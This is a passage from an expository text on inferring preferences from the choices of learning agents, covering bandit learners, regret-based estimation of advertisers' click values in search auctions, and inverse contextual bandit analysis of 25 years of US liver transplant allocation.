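A choice in this setting can lose at most 2, so the average reward lost is at most twice that probability. If m is small compared with T and η is close to zero, the error is of order √(d log K / T), apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. The number of options, K, has little effect on the bound, which rises by about 6% when K goes from 200 to 400.

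Discarding more rounds lowers the error rate among the remaining choices but leaves fewer of them. The next table assumes a record of 10,000 rounds and a learner whose error rate after round m is 10/√m. It compares the bound with the bound for 10,000 flawless choices, ignoring the logarithm.

| Rounds discarded | Later error rate | Error bound, relative to flawless choices |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45% | 9.7 |
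| 1,000 | 32% | 2.9 |
| 2,000 | 22% | 2.0 |
| 3,981 | 16% | 1.9 |
| 6,000 | 13% | 2.1 |
| 9,000 | 11% | 4.0 |

Discarding any number of rounds between 2,000 and 6,000 gives almost the same bound, which helps an observer who doesn't know the error rate. Discarding too few is risky because the bound grows without limit as η approaches one half.

### Whether a good learner meets the condition

Kong and colleagues argue that any ordinary no-regret learner eventually meets the condition. If every mistake adds at least some fixed amount to the regret, and regret grows like √T, the average error rate over the first m rounds shrinks like 1/√m. They also assume that the error rate never rises again, so the later rate is no higher than this average.

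That argument has a gap, because low regret limits only the learner's average error, while the condition must hold in each situation. A film service could be right on 99 evenings out of 100 and wrong every time a documentary is showing. Its average error would be low, but the observer would draw the wrong conclusions about documentaries.

The assumption that every mistake loses at least some fixed amount of reward is also strong when features vary freely. In Kong and colleagues' own tests, the features are random, so the average rewards of the two best options can be arbitrarily close. With 50 features and 200 options, they typically differ by about 0.05, and in roughly one round in ten by less than 0.005. The learner may well choose wrongly in those rounds, though it would lose very little reward by doing so.

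An observer can't check the condition directly without knowing the best options. Kong and colleagues suggest testing whether the learner becomes more predictable. They divided simulated records into ten periods, fitted weights to 80% of the rounds in each, and used them to predict the learner's choices in the remaining rounds. Accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points from the first three periods to the last three. Weights fitted to the last 30% of the record also agreed with the learner more on late rounds than on early ones, by 21 percentage points. This second comparison is less convincing because the test rounds included those used for fitting. Predictability also doesn't establish that the condition holds, since a learner who has settled into a bad habit would be just as predictable.

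### Tests with 200 options

The main tests used 50 features, 200 options and 10,000 rounds, with reward noise that had a standard deviation of 0.1. One learner used a linear version of UCB and the other a linear version of Thompson sampling. The observer fitted a noisily rational model to the choices because finding the weights with the fewest disagreements is computationally difficult. Kong and colleagues compared an observer that kept every round, one that discarded the first T^0.9 rounds, and one that tried many cut-offs and used the best.

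With 10,000 rounds, T^0.9 is 3,981, or 40% of the record. The share falls slowly as records grow, and is still 25% for a million rounds. The results were as follows:

- Keeping every round gave a less accurate direction for the weights than the learner's own estimate.
- Discarding T^0.9 rounds was unreliable in short records, but clearly better than keeping everything in long ones.
- The best cut-off gave an error similar to the learner's own.

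Discarding more rounds first lowered the error and then raised it, as the theory predicts. Tests with 20 features, and with 50 or 100 options, gave similar results.

The comparison with the learner favors the observer, because finding the best cut-off requires knowing the true weights. The T^0.9 rule is the fair test, and it came close to the best cut-off only in the longest records. The guarantee is also weak for a record of this size. It limits a probability, which can't exceed 1 anyway, to ε times a constant, and with the 6,019 rounds that remained, ε alone is about 0.62.

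### Keeping everything

Discarding early rounds may help in practice, but it doesn't make the error shrink at a faster rate. Under Kong and colleagues' assumptions, the share of rounds in the whole record where the learner makes a mistake shrinks like 1/√T. The true weights disagree with the record only on those rounds. The best-fitting weights disagree with it no more often, so the two sets of weights can differ on at most twice that share of rounds. Keeping every round therefore adds an error of order 1/√T, the same rate they prove for discarding. Their tests show that the difference between the two methods' errors can still be large after 10,000 rounds.

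Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, reach the same rate without discarding anything. Their observer updates its estimate after every choice, and they measure how much worse its picks are than the agent's. If Δ is the total reward that the agent has lost through its own mistakes, the observer's additional loss is at most of order

d log T + √(Δ × d log T).

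For a learner whose Δ grows like √T, the additional loss grows only like T^(1/4), apart from a logarithmic factor. The observer's average loss per round, including the learner's own loss, then shrinks like 1/√T. Sakaue and colleagues' result doesn't require each mistake to lose a minimum amount of reward, an error rate below one half, or an observer who knows Δ. If the agent never errs, the average loss shrinks like (log T)/T, which is much faster than Kong and colleagues' bound.

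Other methods model the learning itself instead of just allowing for it. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* estimates how an agent's beliefs changed over the whole record, and *IBCB* (2024) does something similar for a learner that updates its weights after each batch of rounds. Both need assumptions about how the learner updates, which Kong and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### When exploration is signal and when it is noise

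Guo and colleagues estimate rewards from a learner's exploration, while Kong and colleagues discard it. Both can be right, because their learners face different options and their observers want different things. But Kong and colleagues' method would fail in the casino. The friend who played A 98,500 times stopped exploring after round 2,700. Discarding those early rounds leaves 97,300 plays of A, which is the record an expert would produce, and the gaps can't be estimated from it.

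| Options | What settled choices reveal | What exploration can add if the observer knows the learner's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The same in every round | Which option is best | The gaps |
| New features in every round | The direction of the weights | The scale of the weights |
| New prices in every round | Differences in value, in coins | The values of options whose prices never make them a close choice |

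An observer who doesn't know the learner's rule can't use the last column. They can't tell whether a film service recommended a western because the viewer likes westerns or because the service had never tried recommending one. A linear UCB learner is designed to favour options with unfamiliar features, so its early choices systematically mislead anyone who reads them as preferences.

Whether the loss of scale matters depends on the decision. The direction of the weights is enough to pick the best film from any new list described by the same features, and Kong and colleagues score only this ability. Deciding whether tonight's best film is worth two coins more than the second best also requires the scale. Settled choices between films can't reveal it unless the tickets have different prices.

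## Bidders who learn while they bid

In online advertising, every choice has a price, and the prices change constantly. When someone searches for running shoes, the search engine holds an auction for the advertising spaces beside the results. Each advertiser has already submitted a bid, stated as an amount of money per click. The search engine sees the bids but doesn't know how much a click is worth to each advertiser. It would need to know this to predict how a change in the auction rules would affect the advertisers. The advertiser is the learner, and the observer is the search engine or an economist with access to its data.

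Many search engines use a generalized second-price auction (GSP). In its simplest form, the highest bidder gets the most visible ad space, the second highest gets the next most visible, and so on, and each pays the smallest bid that would have kept its space. Suppose a click is worth v coins to the advertiser, P is the probability of a click, and C is the expected payment. The advertiser then gains v × P − C per auction on average. The observer can compute P and C for any bid by rerunning the auction with that bid, so v is the only unknown.

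Economists usually find v by assuming that every advertiser already makes the best possible response to its rivals. If a slightly higher bid would have brought ten more clicks for 40 more coins, a click must be worth about 4 coins, or the advertiser would have changed its bid. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) argues that search advertising rarely settles down enough for this assumption to hold, because advertisers keep launching and withdrawing advertisements and the search engine keeps running experiments. The paper assumes only that the advertiser learns well enough to have low regret.

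### An advertiser with two possible bids

Suppose an advertiser has one rival and can bid high or low. A low bid gets the lower space, where 10% of searchers click and each click costs 1 coin. A high bid gets the top space, where 30% click. The top space costs 2 coins per click in quiet auctions and 4 in busy ones, when the rival bids more. Moving to the top space therefore costs 2.5 coins per extra click in a quiet auction and 5.5 in a busy one.

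The observer has a record of 100 auctions.

| | Quiet auctions | Busy auctions |
|---|---|---|
| High bids | 40 | 20 |
| Low bids | 10 | 30 |

If the advertiser had made the best response every time, the 20 high bids in busy auctions would mean that a click is worth at least 5.5 coins. But the 10 low bids in quiet auctions would mean that it is worth at most 2.5, so no single value fits both sets of bids.

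Nekipelov and colleagues instead compare the advertiser's total gain with what it would have gained from the best single bid, used in every auction. The difference is its regret. (Earlier sections measured regret against the option with the best average payoff. Here the rivals' bids can change in any way, so the comparison is with the bid that turned out best over the whole record.)

Bidding high throughout would have brought 8 more clicks for 38 more coins, and bidding low throughout would have brought 12 fewer clicks and saved 42 coins. If the advertiser's total regret is at most R coins, then

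8v − 38 ≤ R

42 − 12v ≤ R.

Each limit on regret allows a range of values.

| Total regret is at most | Value of a click |
|---|---|
| −6 coins | 4 |
| 0 | 3.5 to 4.75 |
| 10 coins | 2.67 to 6 |
| 30 coins | 1 to 8.5 |

Regret can be negative because the advertiser varied its bids, bidding high more often when the top space was cheap. If a click is worth 4 coins, either fixed bid would have gained 30 coins over the 100 auctions, and the advertiser's actual bids gained 36.

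### The set of values and regrets

With more possible bids, the method works in the same way. For each alternative bid b′, let ΔP(b′) be the change in the average click probability if the advertiser had used b′ throughout, and ΔC(b′) the change in its average payment. A value v and an average regret per auction ε fit the record if, for every b′,

v × ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε.

Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all pairs (v, ε) that satisfy these inequalities the rationalizable set. On a graph with v on the horizontal axis and ε on the vertical, each alternative bid rules out every point below a straight line. The two lines in the example form a V with its point at v = 4 and ε = −0.06, and the set is everything on or above them. More possible bids add more lines, so the V becomes a bowl. The set is always convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For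 any given regret, the values that fit therefore form a single interval.

To compute the set, Nekipelov and colleagues limit bids to whole pennies below some maximum and calculate ΔP and ΔC for each bid. For each level of regret, they take the highest of the lower limits on v and the lowest of the upper limits. If the highest lower limit is above the lowest upper limit, no value fits the record at that level of regret.

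A search engine runs too many auctions to replay them all, so the observer works from a sample. Nekipelov and colleagues proved that with N sampled auctions, the boundary of the estimated set is off by at most order (log N / N)^(1/3), provided the advertiser's costs don't jump as its clicks increase. Halving the error takes a little over eight times as many auctions. The method based on best responses has an error of order N^(−1/3) under similar conditions, so dropping its main assumption multiplies the error by a factor of only (log N)^(1/3).

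That theorem is about locating the set, and a larger sample doesn't make the set smaller. Even if the observer knows the prices exactly, knowing that the advertiser in the example lost at most 10 coins only narrows the value of a click to between 2.67 and 6 coins.

### What the prices add

Without the price changes, even a record with no regret might not set an upper limit on what a click is worth to the advertiser. Suppose all 100 auctions had been quiet and the advertiser had bid high in every one. The observer would learn only that a click is worth at least 2.5 coins, just as someone watching an expert who always plays machine A learns only that A is best. The busy auctions provide the upper limit, because an advertiser with a very high value would have paid for the top space in those too.

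As with the casino machines whose fees changed, the advertiser doesn't have to explore for this to work. If it bid high in all the quiet auctions and no others, we could infer that it values a click at between 2.5 and 5.5 coins. More price levels between those two would narrow the range.

The absolute value of a click can also be inferred from prices, whereas the absolute average reward of a machine in the casino could not be inferred. If each click were worth 0.2 coins more, the top space would gain more value than the lower one because it gets more clicks.

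The observer needs to know what every alternative bid would have brought, which a search engine can calculate but an outsider usually can't. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that an observer who sees only the results of the actual bids can estimate what the other bids would have brought if the bidder explores enough and the observer knows how likely the bidder was to try each bid. The limits on v are then statistical estimates.

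### A week of bids on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to nine advertisers' accounts on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, over one week. All nine advertisers were in the same industry and changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, which suggests that software was choosing the bids. Each account had many listings, and each listing paired an advertisement with a keyword and had its own bid.

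To get one number per listing, they chose the value with the smallest relative regret, meaning regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have gained. They found that:

- In each account, about 30% of the listings had a smallest relative regret of almost exactly zero or below.
- The rest were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%.
- The average bid was about 60% of the estimated value.
- Listings with more regret bid a slightly smaller share of their value, but the correlation was weak.

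They think bidding had settled in the listings with almost no regret, and that advertisers were still learning in the others. In one listing with higher regret, the advertiser had been raising its bid during the week, which fits that interpretation. But the method assumes that a click's value stayed the same all week, and a change in that value could also look like regret.

Bidding below the value of a click makes sense in a GSP auction, since a lower ad slot may be cheap enough to be the better bargain. It is impossible to tell from these data whether 60% is the right figure, because nobody outside the advertisers' firms knew what the clicks were worth.

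### People whose true values were known

Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, could check the estimates because they had assigned the values. They used data from an earlier experiment in which 120 people played advertisers in groups of five. Each group took part in 1,500 auctions, one per second, and players could change their bids at any time. A click was worth 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, depending on the player. The five advertising spaces had click rates from 2% to 38%.

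Half of the groups played GSP auctions, and half played Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auctions, which charge each bidder for the loss its presence causes the others, so bidding one's true value is always best. Within each half, some groups knew their values and the rest had to work them out from their payoffs.

For each player, Nisan and Noti tried every value of a click from 1 to 60 coins. For each value, they calculated the player's total regret, which is how much more the player would have gained by always using the best fixed bid from 1 to 60. Their estimate is the value with the smallest total regret. They treated the first half of the auctions as a learning phase and used only auctions 751 to 1,500, by which point regret had levelled off. The test therefore covers fairly experienced bidders and leaves out the period of fastest learning.

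Even the experienced players were far from an equilibrium. They changed their bids more and more often as the game went on. Only 13.3% of the GSP auctions had bids that were consistent with the kind of equilibrium the standard method assumes for at least one set of values.

The table gives the root-mean-square error of each method, as a percentage of the true value.

| Auction | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
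| VCG | Smallest regret | 23.37% |
| VCG | Average bid, assuming players bid their true values | 23.38% |
| GSP | Smallest regret | 25.51% |
| GSP | Best response to the rivals' usual bids | 28.94% |
| GSP | Equilibrium in every auction | 30.60% |

Only the difference between the first and last GSP methods was statistically significant, so the weaker assumption did at least as well as the stronger ones. The same procedure also worked for both kinds of auction.

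None of the methods did very well, though. Someone who ignored the bids and guessed 33 coins for every player would have had an error of 30.7%. Guessing 28.5 for everyone would have reduced it to 26.7%, which is better than both equilibrium methods in the GSP auctions and close to the regret method. (That guesser would need to know the five possible values, which the observer of a real auction doesn't.)

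The errors were largest for players with low values. In the VCG auctions, the regret method was off by around 40% for players with a value of 21 and by about 13% for those with a value of 45. A player with the lowest value does best by accepting a space that hardly anyone clicks on. Nisan and Noti suggest that these players found this frustrating and kept trying to win better spaces that weren't worth the price to them. The lowest-value players' gains fell more than 50% short of what the best fixed bid would have earned, compared with less than 6% for players with the highest value.

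Such overbidding raises the method's estimate of what a click is worth. In the GSP auctions, the method overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average, enough to turn a value of 21 coins into an estimate of about 29. More data from the same players wouldn't fix this, because their mistakes all went in the same direction.

Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos (2017), in *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets*, blame part of this failure on relative regret, which favours high values because the same loss is a smaller share of a larger gain. They expected absolute regret to work even for low-value bidders. But the procedure that Nisan and Noti describe in 2018 minimizes absolute regret, measured in coins, and still overestimates the low values.

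### Quantal regret

Choosing the value with the smallest regret ignores how quickly regret rises on either side of it. In the example with two bids, a click worth 5 coins would imply a regret of 2 coins and a click worth 3 coins a regret of 6, so 5 is more plausible than 3 if bidders make small mistakes. Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, use this information by assuming that players are more likely to produce sequences of actions with lower regret. The estimate is a weighted average of all the candidate values,

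Σ v × exp(−λR(v)) / Σ exp(−λR(v)),

where R(v) is the regret if a click is worth v, and λ determines how sharply the weights fall as regret rises.

If the candidates are the whole numbers from 1 to 8 coins, and λ is 0.1 for each coin of total regret, the estimate in the example is 4.3 instead of 4. A very large λ brings it back to 4, while a λ of zero gives 4.5, the plain average of the candidates. The formula resembles the Boltzmann model of a noisily rational agent, with λ in place of β, but it applies to the record as a whole, so it allows a bidder to make most of its mistakes early.

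Nisan and Noti tested the method on their auction data and on earlier experiments with simple games, in which two players each choose between two actions. The method was consistently and significantly more precise than methods based on Nash equilibrium, in which every player plays a best response to the others.

Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, compared quantal regret on such games with methods that assume an equilibrium among players with realistic human habits. Those methods hit the true values more often, but quantal regret had a smaller mean squared error overall, which can happen if the other methods' misses are larger.

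### Predicting the next bid

The true values are unknown in real auctions, but one can still test whether the estimates help to predict later bids. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) did this in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* for thousands of bidders on 13 popular Bing keywords over two weeks. They had estimates of the clicks and costs each bidder would have had at 12 multiples of its actual bid, from a tenth to five times. When they estimated each bidder's value separately for each day, quantal regret gave steadier results than choosing the value with the smallest regret.

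Predicting a bid also requires a model of how the bidder learns. Their main model changes the bid by a small step each hour, raising it if a higher bid would have gained more in the last hour and lowering it if a higher bid would have gained less. They fitted the step size to each bidder's earlier bids.

The ordinary test was to predict the last tenth of each bidder's record from the rest. A harder one was to predict daytime bids from night-time bids on days when the bidder bid much more in the daytime. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the actual bid, excluding outliers.

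| Model | Ordinary test | Night to day |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the last hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |
| Bidder who learns in small steps | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Best of four forecasting programs without price data | 10.4% | 19.1% |

The learning model did much better than the best-response model in the ordinary test, and better than everything else in the harder test, where conditions changed. The forecasting programs tended to predict that bidders would carry on as before, while the learning model could respond to new prices. When one of these programs was given price data, its error in the harder test was close to the learning model's.

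Good predictions don't prove that the estimated values are right. Noti and Syrgkanis also tried a model in which bidders care about the visibility of their advertisements as well as clicks. In the ordinary test it reduced the median error from 9.3% to 7.8% and improved the predictions for 68% of bidders. If advertisers do care about visibility, a method that assumes they want only clicks will estimate the value of a click incorrectly.

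### Bidders with small budgets

Prices reveal little about a bidder who has run out of money. Jalaly and colleagues studied estate agents who bid for advertising space on the property website Zillow, most of whom had small monthly budgets. Zillow spread each agent's spending over the month by entering the agent in only some auctions.

An agent who will spend the whole budget in any case should choose the bid that buys the most views. That bid is the same whether a view is worth slightly more than its price or ten times its price. Jalaly and colleagues warn that bids may then contain too little information to infer the value of a view, even if the agent is perfectly rational.

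Jalaly and colleagues therefore used the inferred values for a more modest purpose, to test the bids that Zillow recommended to each agent and that many agents ignored. They took the value that made each agent's own bids look best and asked whether the recommended bid would have done better at that value. It would have for half of the agents who ignored the recommendation. Because the choice of value favoured the agents' own bids, this is stronger evidence against those bids than the same result with a neutral estimate.

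The same choice can hide bad behaviour. Hartline describes a proposal to audit pricing software by checking whether sellers have low regret, assuming whatever production costs make their regret smallest. In a simulation, sellers' software sometimes settled on high prices that would have been competitive if the sellers' costs had been higher. An auditor who didn't know the costs would have passed these sellers.

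### Choosing a limit on regret

An observer who wants a range of values instead of a single estimate has to decide how much regret to allow. *Estimation of Games under No Regret* (Lomys and Magnolfi, 2024) takes this limit from mathematical guarantees for learning algorithms. In the paper's simulations, two sellers repeatedly chose among five prices, and their costs came from a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The observer knew how prices affected sales, but not the costs.

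With 500,000 rounds, the observer could say with 95% confidence only that the standard deviation was below 9.30. With 4 million rounds, the observer could place the standard deviation between 0.83 and 1.61 and the mean between 2.83 and 3.15.

These ranges are wide because the guarantees have to hold even in the least favourable surroundings for a seller. After 100,000 rounds, the sellers' actual regret was about a hundredth of the limit that the observer had to allow. When Lomys and Magnolfi replaced that limit with one based on the regret in their simulations, 100,000 rounds gave narrower ranges for both numbers than 4 million had before. But to run such simulations for a real market, the observer needs a good idea of which algorithm the sellers use.

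## Doctors whose judgement changes over the years

The methods for bidders assume that a click is worth the same throughout the record, but doctors who choose which patient gets a donor liver may change their minds over the decades about who should come first. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar try to recover both the rewards and this change of mind from one record of choices. They estimate how much each feature of a patient really matters and how much the doctor thought it mattered at each point in time.

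Their model is a linear contextual bandit. When a liver arrives, the doctor sees a list of features for each waiting patient, such as age and blood-test results. The benefit of a transplant is a weighted sum of the recipient's features, plus luck. The doctor doesn't know the weights, and in each round does the following:

1. The doctor draws a set of weights at random from their current beliefs, as in Thompson sampling.
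2. They score every patient with those weights and choose one according to the Boltzmann model, so patients with higher scores are more likely to get the liver.
3. They see how the transplant turns out and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

The observer sees the patients' features and the choice, but not the beliefs, the drawn weights or the outcome.

Suppose there is a single feature, and the doctor believes its weight is 0.2, give or take 0.1. A patient who scores 1 on that feature gets a benefit of 0.4, and luck typically shifts benefits by 0.1. The doctor now believes the weight is 0.3, give or take 0.07. If the benefit had been 0.1, the new estimate would have been 0.15, again give or take 0.07. The observer can therefore work out the doctor's uncertainty from the choices alone, as with Petriconi and colleagues' learners, but the estimate also depends on outcomes that the observer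 can't see.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

An observer who knew the doctor's initial beliefs and every outcome could calculate all the later beliefs exactly. Hüyük and colleagues therefore treat the outcomes as missing data. Their Bayesian version starts with a guess at the true weights and at the doctor's initial beliefs, and then works as follows:

1. It samples a complete set of outcomes that fits the current guesses and the weights the doctor might have drawn in each round.
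2. It calculates the beliefs that those outcomes would have produced.
3. For each round, it draws two candidate sets of weights from those beliefs and favours the one that better explains the doctor's choice. If the first makes that choice 30% likely and the second 60%, it keeps the first half the time.
4. After many passes through these steps, it adjusts the guesses to make the sampled histories more probable, and starts again.

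The experiments used 100 cycles, each of which kept 1,000 sampled histories. The result is one estimate of the true weights and a collection of plausible paths for the doctor's beliefs. The true weights affect the doctor's choices only through the outcomes and the beliefs, so the estimate is only as reliable as the assumption that the doctor updates by Bayes' rule.

The other version drops that assumption and lets the beliefs drift, with the doctor's average weights taking a small random step in any direction each round. With the settings used in the experiments, a weight would typically move by 0.007 in one decision and by 0.16 over 500. The method alternates between sampling the path of the average weights and sampling the weights drawn in each round. It doesn't use outcomes, and it returns the path but no estimate of the true weights.

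The weights that the drifting version returns may not represent the doctor's beliefs. They explain the choices made around each date, but a doctor who had learned nothing and had come to want different things could produce the same path. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of small steps, because with eight features and 500 decisions the path consists of 4,000 numbers, while each choice between two patients provides at most one bit of information.

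### Tests with simulated doctors

Hüyük and colleagues tested both versions on simulated doctors who chose between real patients. Each record had 500 decisions between two patients. The true weights came from a regression on how long real recipients had survived. The table gives the total absolute error in the eight believed weights, averaged over the record and then over five runs. The "equal weights" column is for an observer who ignores the choices and gives every feature the same weight.

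| Simulated doctor | Equal weights | Noisy expert | Bayesian version | Drifting version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true weights | 0.477 | 0.252 | 0.120 | 0.201 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.395 | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| Optimistic, like UCB | 0.391 | 0.241 | 0.121 | 0.152 |
| Greedy | 0.385 | 0.248 | 0.120 | 0.149 |
| Learns everything at once, halfway through | 0.238 | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.150 |
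| Learns at a steady pace | 0.238 | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.134 |
| Learns, then forgets | 0.238 | 0.154 | 0.147 | 0.140 |

The Bayesian version did best when the doctor's beliefs followed Bayes' rule, and the drifting version did best otherwise. But the top row is suspicious. The doctor there knows the weights, as the noisy-expert method assumes, so that method should have done very well. Its error had a standard error of 0.24, which suggests that the calculation went badly wrong in one or two of the five runs. Some of the Bayesian version's advantage may therefore come from more reliable computation rather than a better model of learning.

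The Bayesian version's error in estimating the true weights was about 0.15 for the three doctors who updated by Bayes' rule, compared with 0.22 to 0.27 for the noisy-expert method. For the doctor who learned and then forgot, the two methods' errors were nearly equal, at 0.246 and 0.251. Another method assumes that later choices earn more than earlier ones, and it did three times worse than equal weights. If later patients are sicker, their outcomes can be worse even when the doctor's judgement has improved.

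One alternative is to split the record into periods and treat the doctor as an expert with fixed weights in each, but this usually gave worse estimates of the doctor's beliefs than using one set of weights for the whole record. With ten periods, each estimate rests on only 50 decisions, and nothing learned from one period carries over to the next.

Hüyük and colleagues also made the rewards depend on the squares of three features, without giving the observer this information. For the doctor who learned at a steady pace, the Bayesian version's error rose to 0.378, worse than the 0.332 for equal weights, while the drifting version's error was 0.204.

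In all of these tests, the observer was given the correct level of noise in the doctor's choices. No theorem shows that either version gets closer to the truth as the record grows. Kong and colleagues doubt that the true weights can be recovered in general, because many sets of weights can lead to the same ranking of the options.

### A faster method for decisions made in batches

Sampling thousands of possible histories is slow, and the Bayesian version has to update the beliefs after every decision. A hospital might instead review its results once a year and keep the same policy in between. In *IBCB*, Xu, Shen and colleagues propose a much faster method for learners that update in batches like this. (Zhang, one of its authors, lists a journal version in 2026.)

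Xu and colleagues assume that the learner estimates the weights by ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the estimates towards zero. Those estimates depend on the hidden rewards, so the researchers replace each hidden reward with its average, the true weights applied to the chosen option's features. The learner's estimate at any time then becomes a known linear function of the true weights.

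If the learner follows a linear version of UCB, the chosen option's estimated reward plus its exploration bonus must be at least as high as every other option's. Each choice therefore gives one simple inequality for every option not chosen. In the tests, 20 batches of 1,000 choices among ten options produce up to 180,000 inequalities. The method looks for the smallest weights that satisfy them all, which standard software can do in seconds.

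The bonus sets the scale of the weights, so guessing its size wrong multiplies them all by the same factor, as happened with the gaps of a UCB learner in the casino.

For Thompson sampling, the method replaces the random part of each score with its average, which is zero. Weights of zero then satisfy every inequality and are also the smallest possible, which is the same degeneracy that Ng and Russell found for experts. The estimates in the tests weren't zero, so they must depend on something outside the stated problem, such as how precisely the software solves it.

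The next table shows results for simulated UCB learners with noiseless rewards. Agreement is the share of new choices on which the inferred weights and the learner's final policy give the same option.

| Method | Agreement | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' method | 86% | 7 seconds |
| Noisy expert | 83% | 37 seconds |
| Bayesian version, on a sample of the data | 80% | 86 seconds |
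| Copying the choices directly | 79% | 117 seconds |

The comparison isn't quite fair to the Bayesian version, which had only part of the record and wrongly assumed that the learner updated after every choice.

Xu and colleagues also trained a new learner on the inferred rewards and checked how often it repeated the original learner's choices. With UCB, it repeated 88% of them, as many as a learner trained on the true rewards. With Thompson sampling, it repeated only 57% and 61% in two tests with different levels of noise, while a learner trained on the true rewards repeated about 87%. The inferred weights still agreed with the Thompson learner's final policy on 86% to 88% of new choices. A likely explanation is that the method recovered the direction of the weights but not their scale, which affects how long a learner explores.

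On film ratings from MovieLens, the method again did slightly better than the noisy-expert method for UCB, with 88% agreement against 86%, but slightly worse for Thompson sampling, with 84% against 87%. In both cases, the films it chose earned almost the same average reward as those chosen by the noisy-expert method.

### Twenty-five years of liver transplants

Hüyük and colleagues applied the drifting version to records of American patients who registered for a liver transplant between 1995 and 2020. Of the 308,912 patients, they kept the 31,059 adults who had received a liver from an adult donor and had complete data. They sampled 2,500 of these transplants and compared each recipient with two other patients picked at random from that day's waiting list.

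The eight features were age, blood-group mismatch, difference in body weight between donor and patient, dialysis, life support and three blood tests. The blood tests were creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail; bilirubin, a pigment that a failing liver doesn't clear; and INR, which measures how slowly blood clots. Each feature's importance was the size of its weight divided by the total size of all eight weights.

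Creatinine and INR were among the least important features in 2000. Both became much more important over the following years, less important towards the end of the decade, and steadily more important again from 2015. Bilirubin's importance didn't start to rise until 2008.

These dates fit the history of American transplant policy quite well. As Dogan and Gurakar (2015), in *Liver Transplantation Update*, describe, livers went to patients until February 2002 according to waiting time and an older score that relied partly on doctors' subjective assessments. On 27 February 2002, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) replaced that score. MELD is a formula based on the three blood tests:

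9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin).

Some patients need a transplant even though their blood tests look fairly good. *Hepatocellular Carcinoma, Alpha Fetoprotein, and Liver Allocation for Transplantation* explains that people with liver cancer often keep enough liver function that they ranked too low for a transplant on the earlier score, so they got special priority. Under MELD, they receive exception points. Hüyük and colleagues attribute the decline in the importance of creatinine and INR to growing use of these points. They attribute the rise that began in 2015 to a new cap on the points.

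Bilirubin fits less well. They suggest that its importance rose late because MELD gives it the smallest multiplier. But bilirubin varies much more than INR. A rise in bilirubin from 1 to 20 adds 11.3 points to the score, as much as a rise in INR from 1 to 2.75. They warn that looking for trends first and explaining them afterwards is not a valid use of the method, and their explanation for bilirubin comes close to that.

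The data also leave out much of what decided who got a liver. Hüyük and colleagues say that waiting time was the dominant factor before 2002, but it isn't one of the eight features, and neither are exception points or the distance between donor and patient. They excluded everyone who never had a transplant, so no comparison includes a patient who died waiting. The record also combines decisions from many hospitals, so it can't show how one doctor's beliefs changed.

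The paper doesn't test how well the inferred weights predict real choices, on the grounds that no part of the record can be held back when the path depends on every round. This seems too pessimistic for the drifting version, because an observer could hide every tenth choice and predict it from the weights inferred from neighbouring choices. That would be a useful check on the predictions, although it wouldn't show what anyone believed.

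### Learning, new rules or new goals

The liver study shows that the weights changed, but it probably doesn't show that doctors learned. *Worse Outcomes Associated With Liver Transplants* reports that MELD was a response to a government order to put less emphasis on waiting time. Doctors would have had to follow the new ranking even if their opinion of creatinine had never changed.

In one of Hüyük and colleagues' simulations, doctors decided by waiting time alone, switched to the MELD formula for the middle third of 2,500 decisions, and then switched back. The drifting version of the method tracked both switches, with an error of 0.308, compared with 1.158 for a single fixed set of weights. The simulated doctors learned nothing and only followed two changes of policy, but the method still represents the result as a path of beliefs.

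The rise, fall and second rise of INR is evidence against ordinary learning. A Bayesian learner's beliefs settle as outcomes accumulate. In the example with one feature, the first outcome moves the estimate halfway towards the value implied by that outcome, but the hundredth moves it only about 1% of the way. A learner that had seen the outcomes of thousands of transplants would be unlikely to reverse its judgement twice unless the patients or the treatments had changed.

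Changes in a doctor's goals are even harder to detect than changes in the rules, because nobody announces them. Suppose the weight a doctor gives to INR triples. The doctor may have learned that a high INR predicts death on the waiting list three times as strongly as they had thought. Or they may have come to care three times as much about preventing those deaths, compared with giving other patients more years of life. The weight is the product of the predictive strength and the concern, so either change leads to the same choices. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, applied to a doctor whose goals can change over time.

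The Bayesian version separates beliefs from goals only by assuming that the goals are fixed. It would treat a real change in goals as a run of surprising outcomes. Hüyük and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't identify anyone's real intentions, and describe it as a way to investigate hypotheses about behaviour.

A change in the mix of patients can also look like a change in doctors' judgement. If more people with liver cancer join the list and receive exception points, more livers go to patients with a low INR, and INR appears to matter less. Data from one German hospital suggest that this effect can be large. *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival* reports that the average MELD score at transplant, calculated from blood tests, rose from 15.8 in 2005 to 20.1 in 2012. Without emergency and exception cases, it rose almost twice as much, from 14.5 to 22.5.

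That hospital also shows that a gradual change needn't be a sign of learning. Germany switched to MELD on a single day, 16 December 2006, but the scores of its transplant patients were still rising years later.

### Evidence that could separate them

Different places adopted the same rule at different times, which helps to isolate its effect. The United States switched in February 2002, Germany in December 2006, and São Paulo, according to *The Impact of the Introduction of MELD*, on 15 July 2006. If the weight doctors give to INR jumps in each place when the rule changes there, the rule is the likely cause. If doctors were learning from the same published research, the weight should start to move at about the same time everywhere, including in places that hadn't yet changed their rules.

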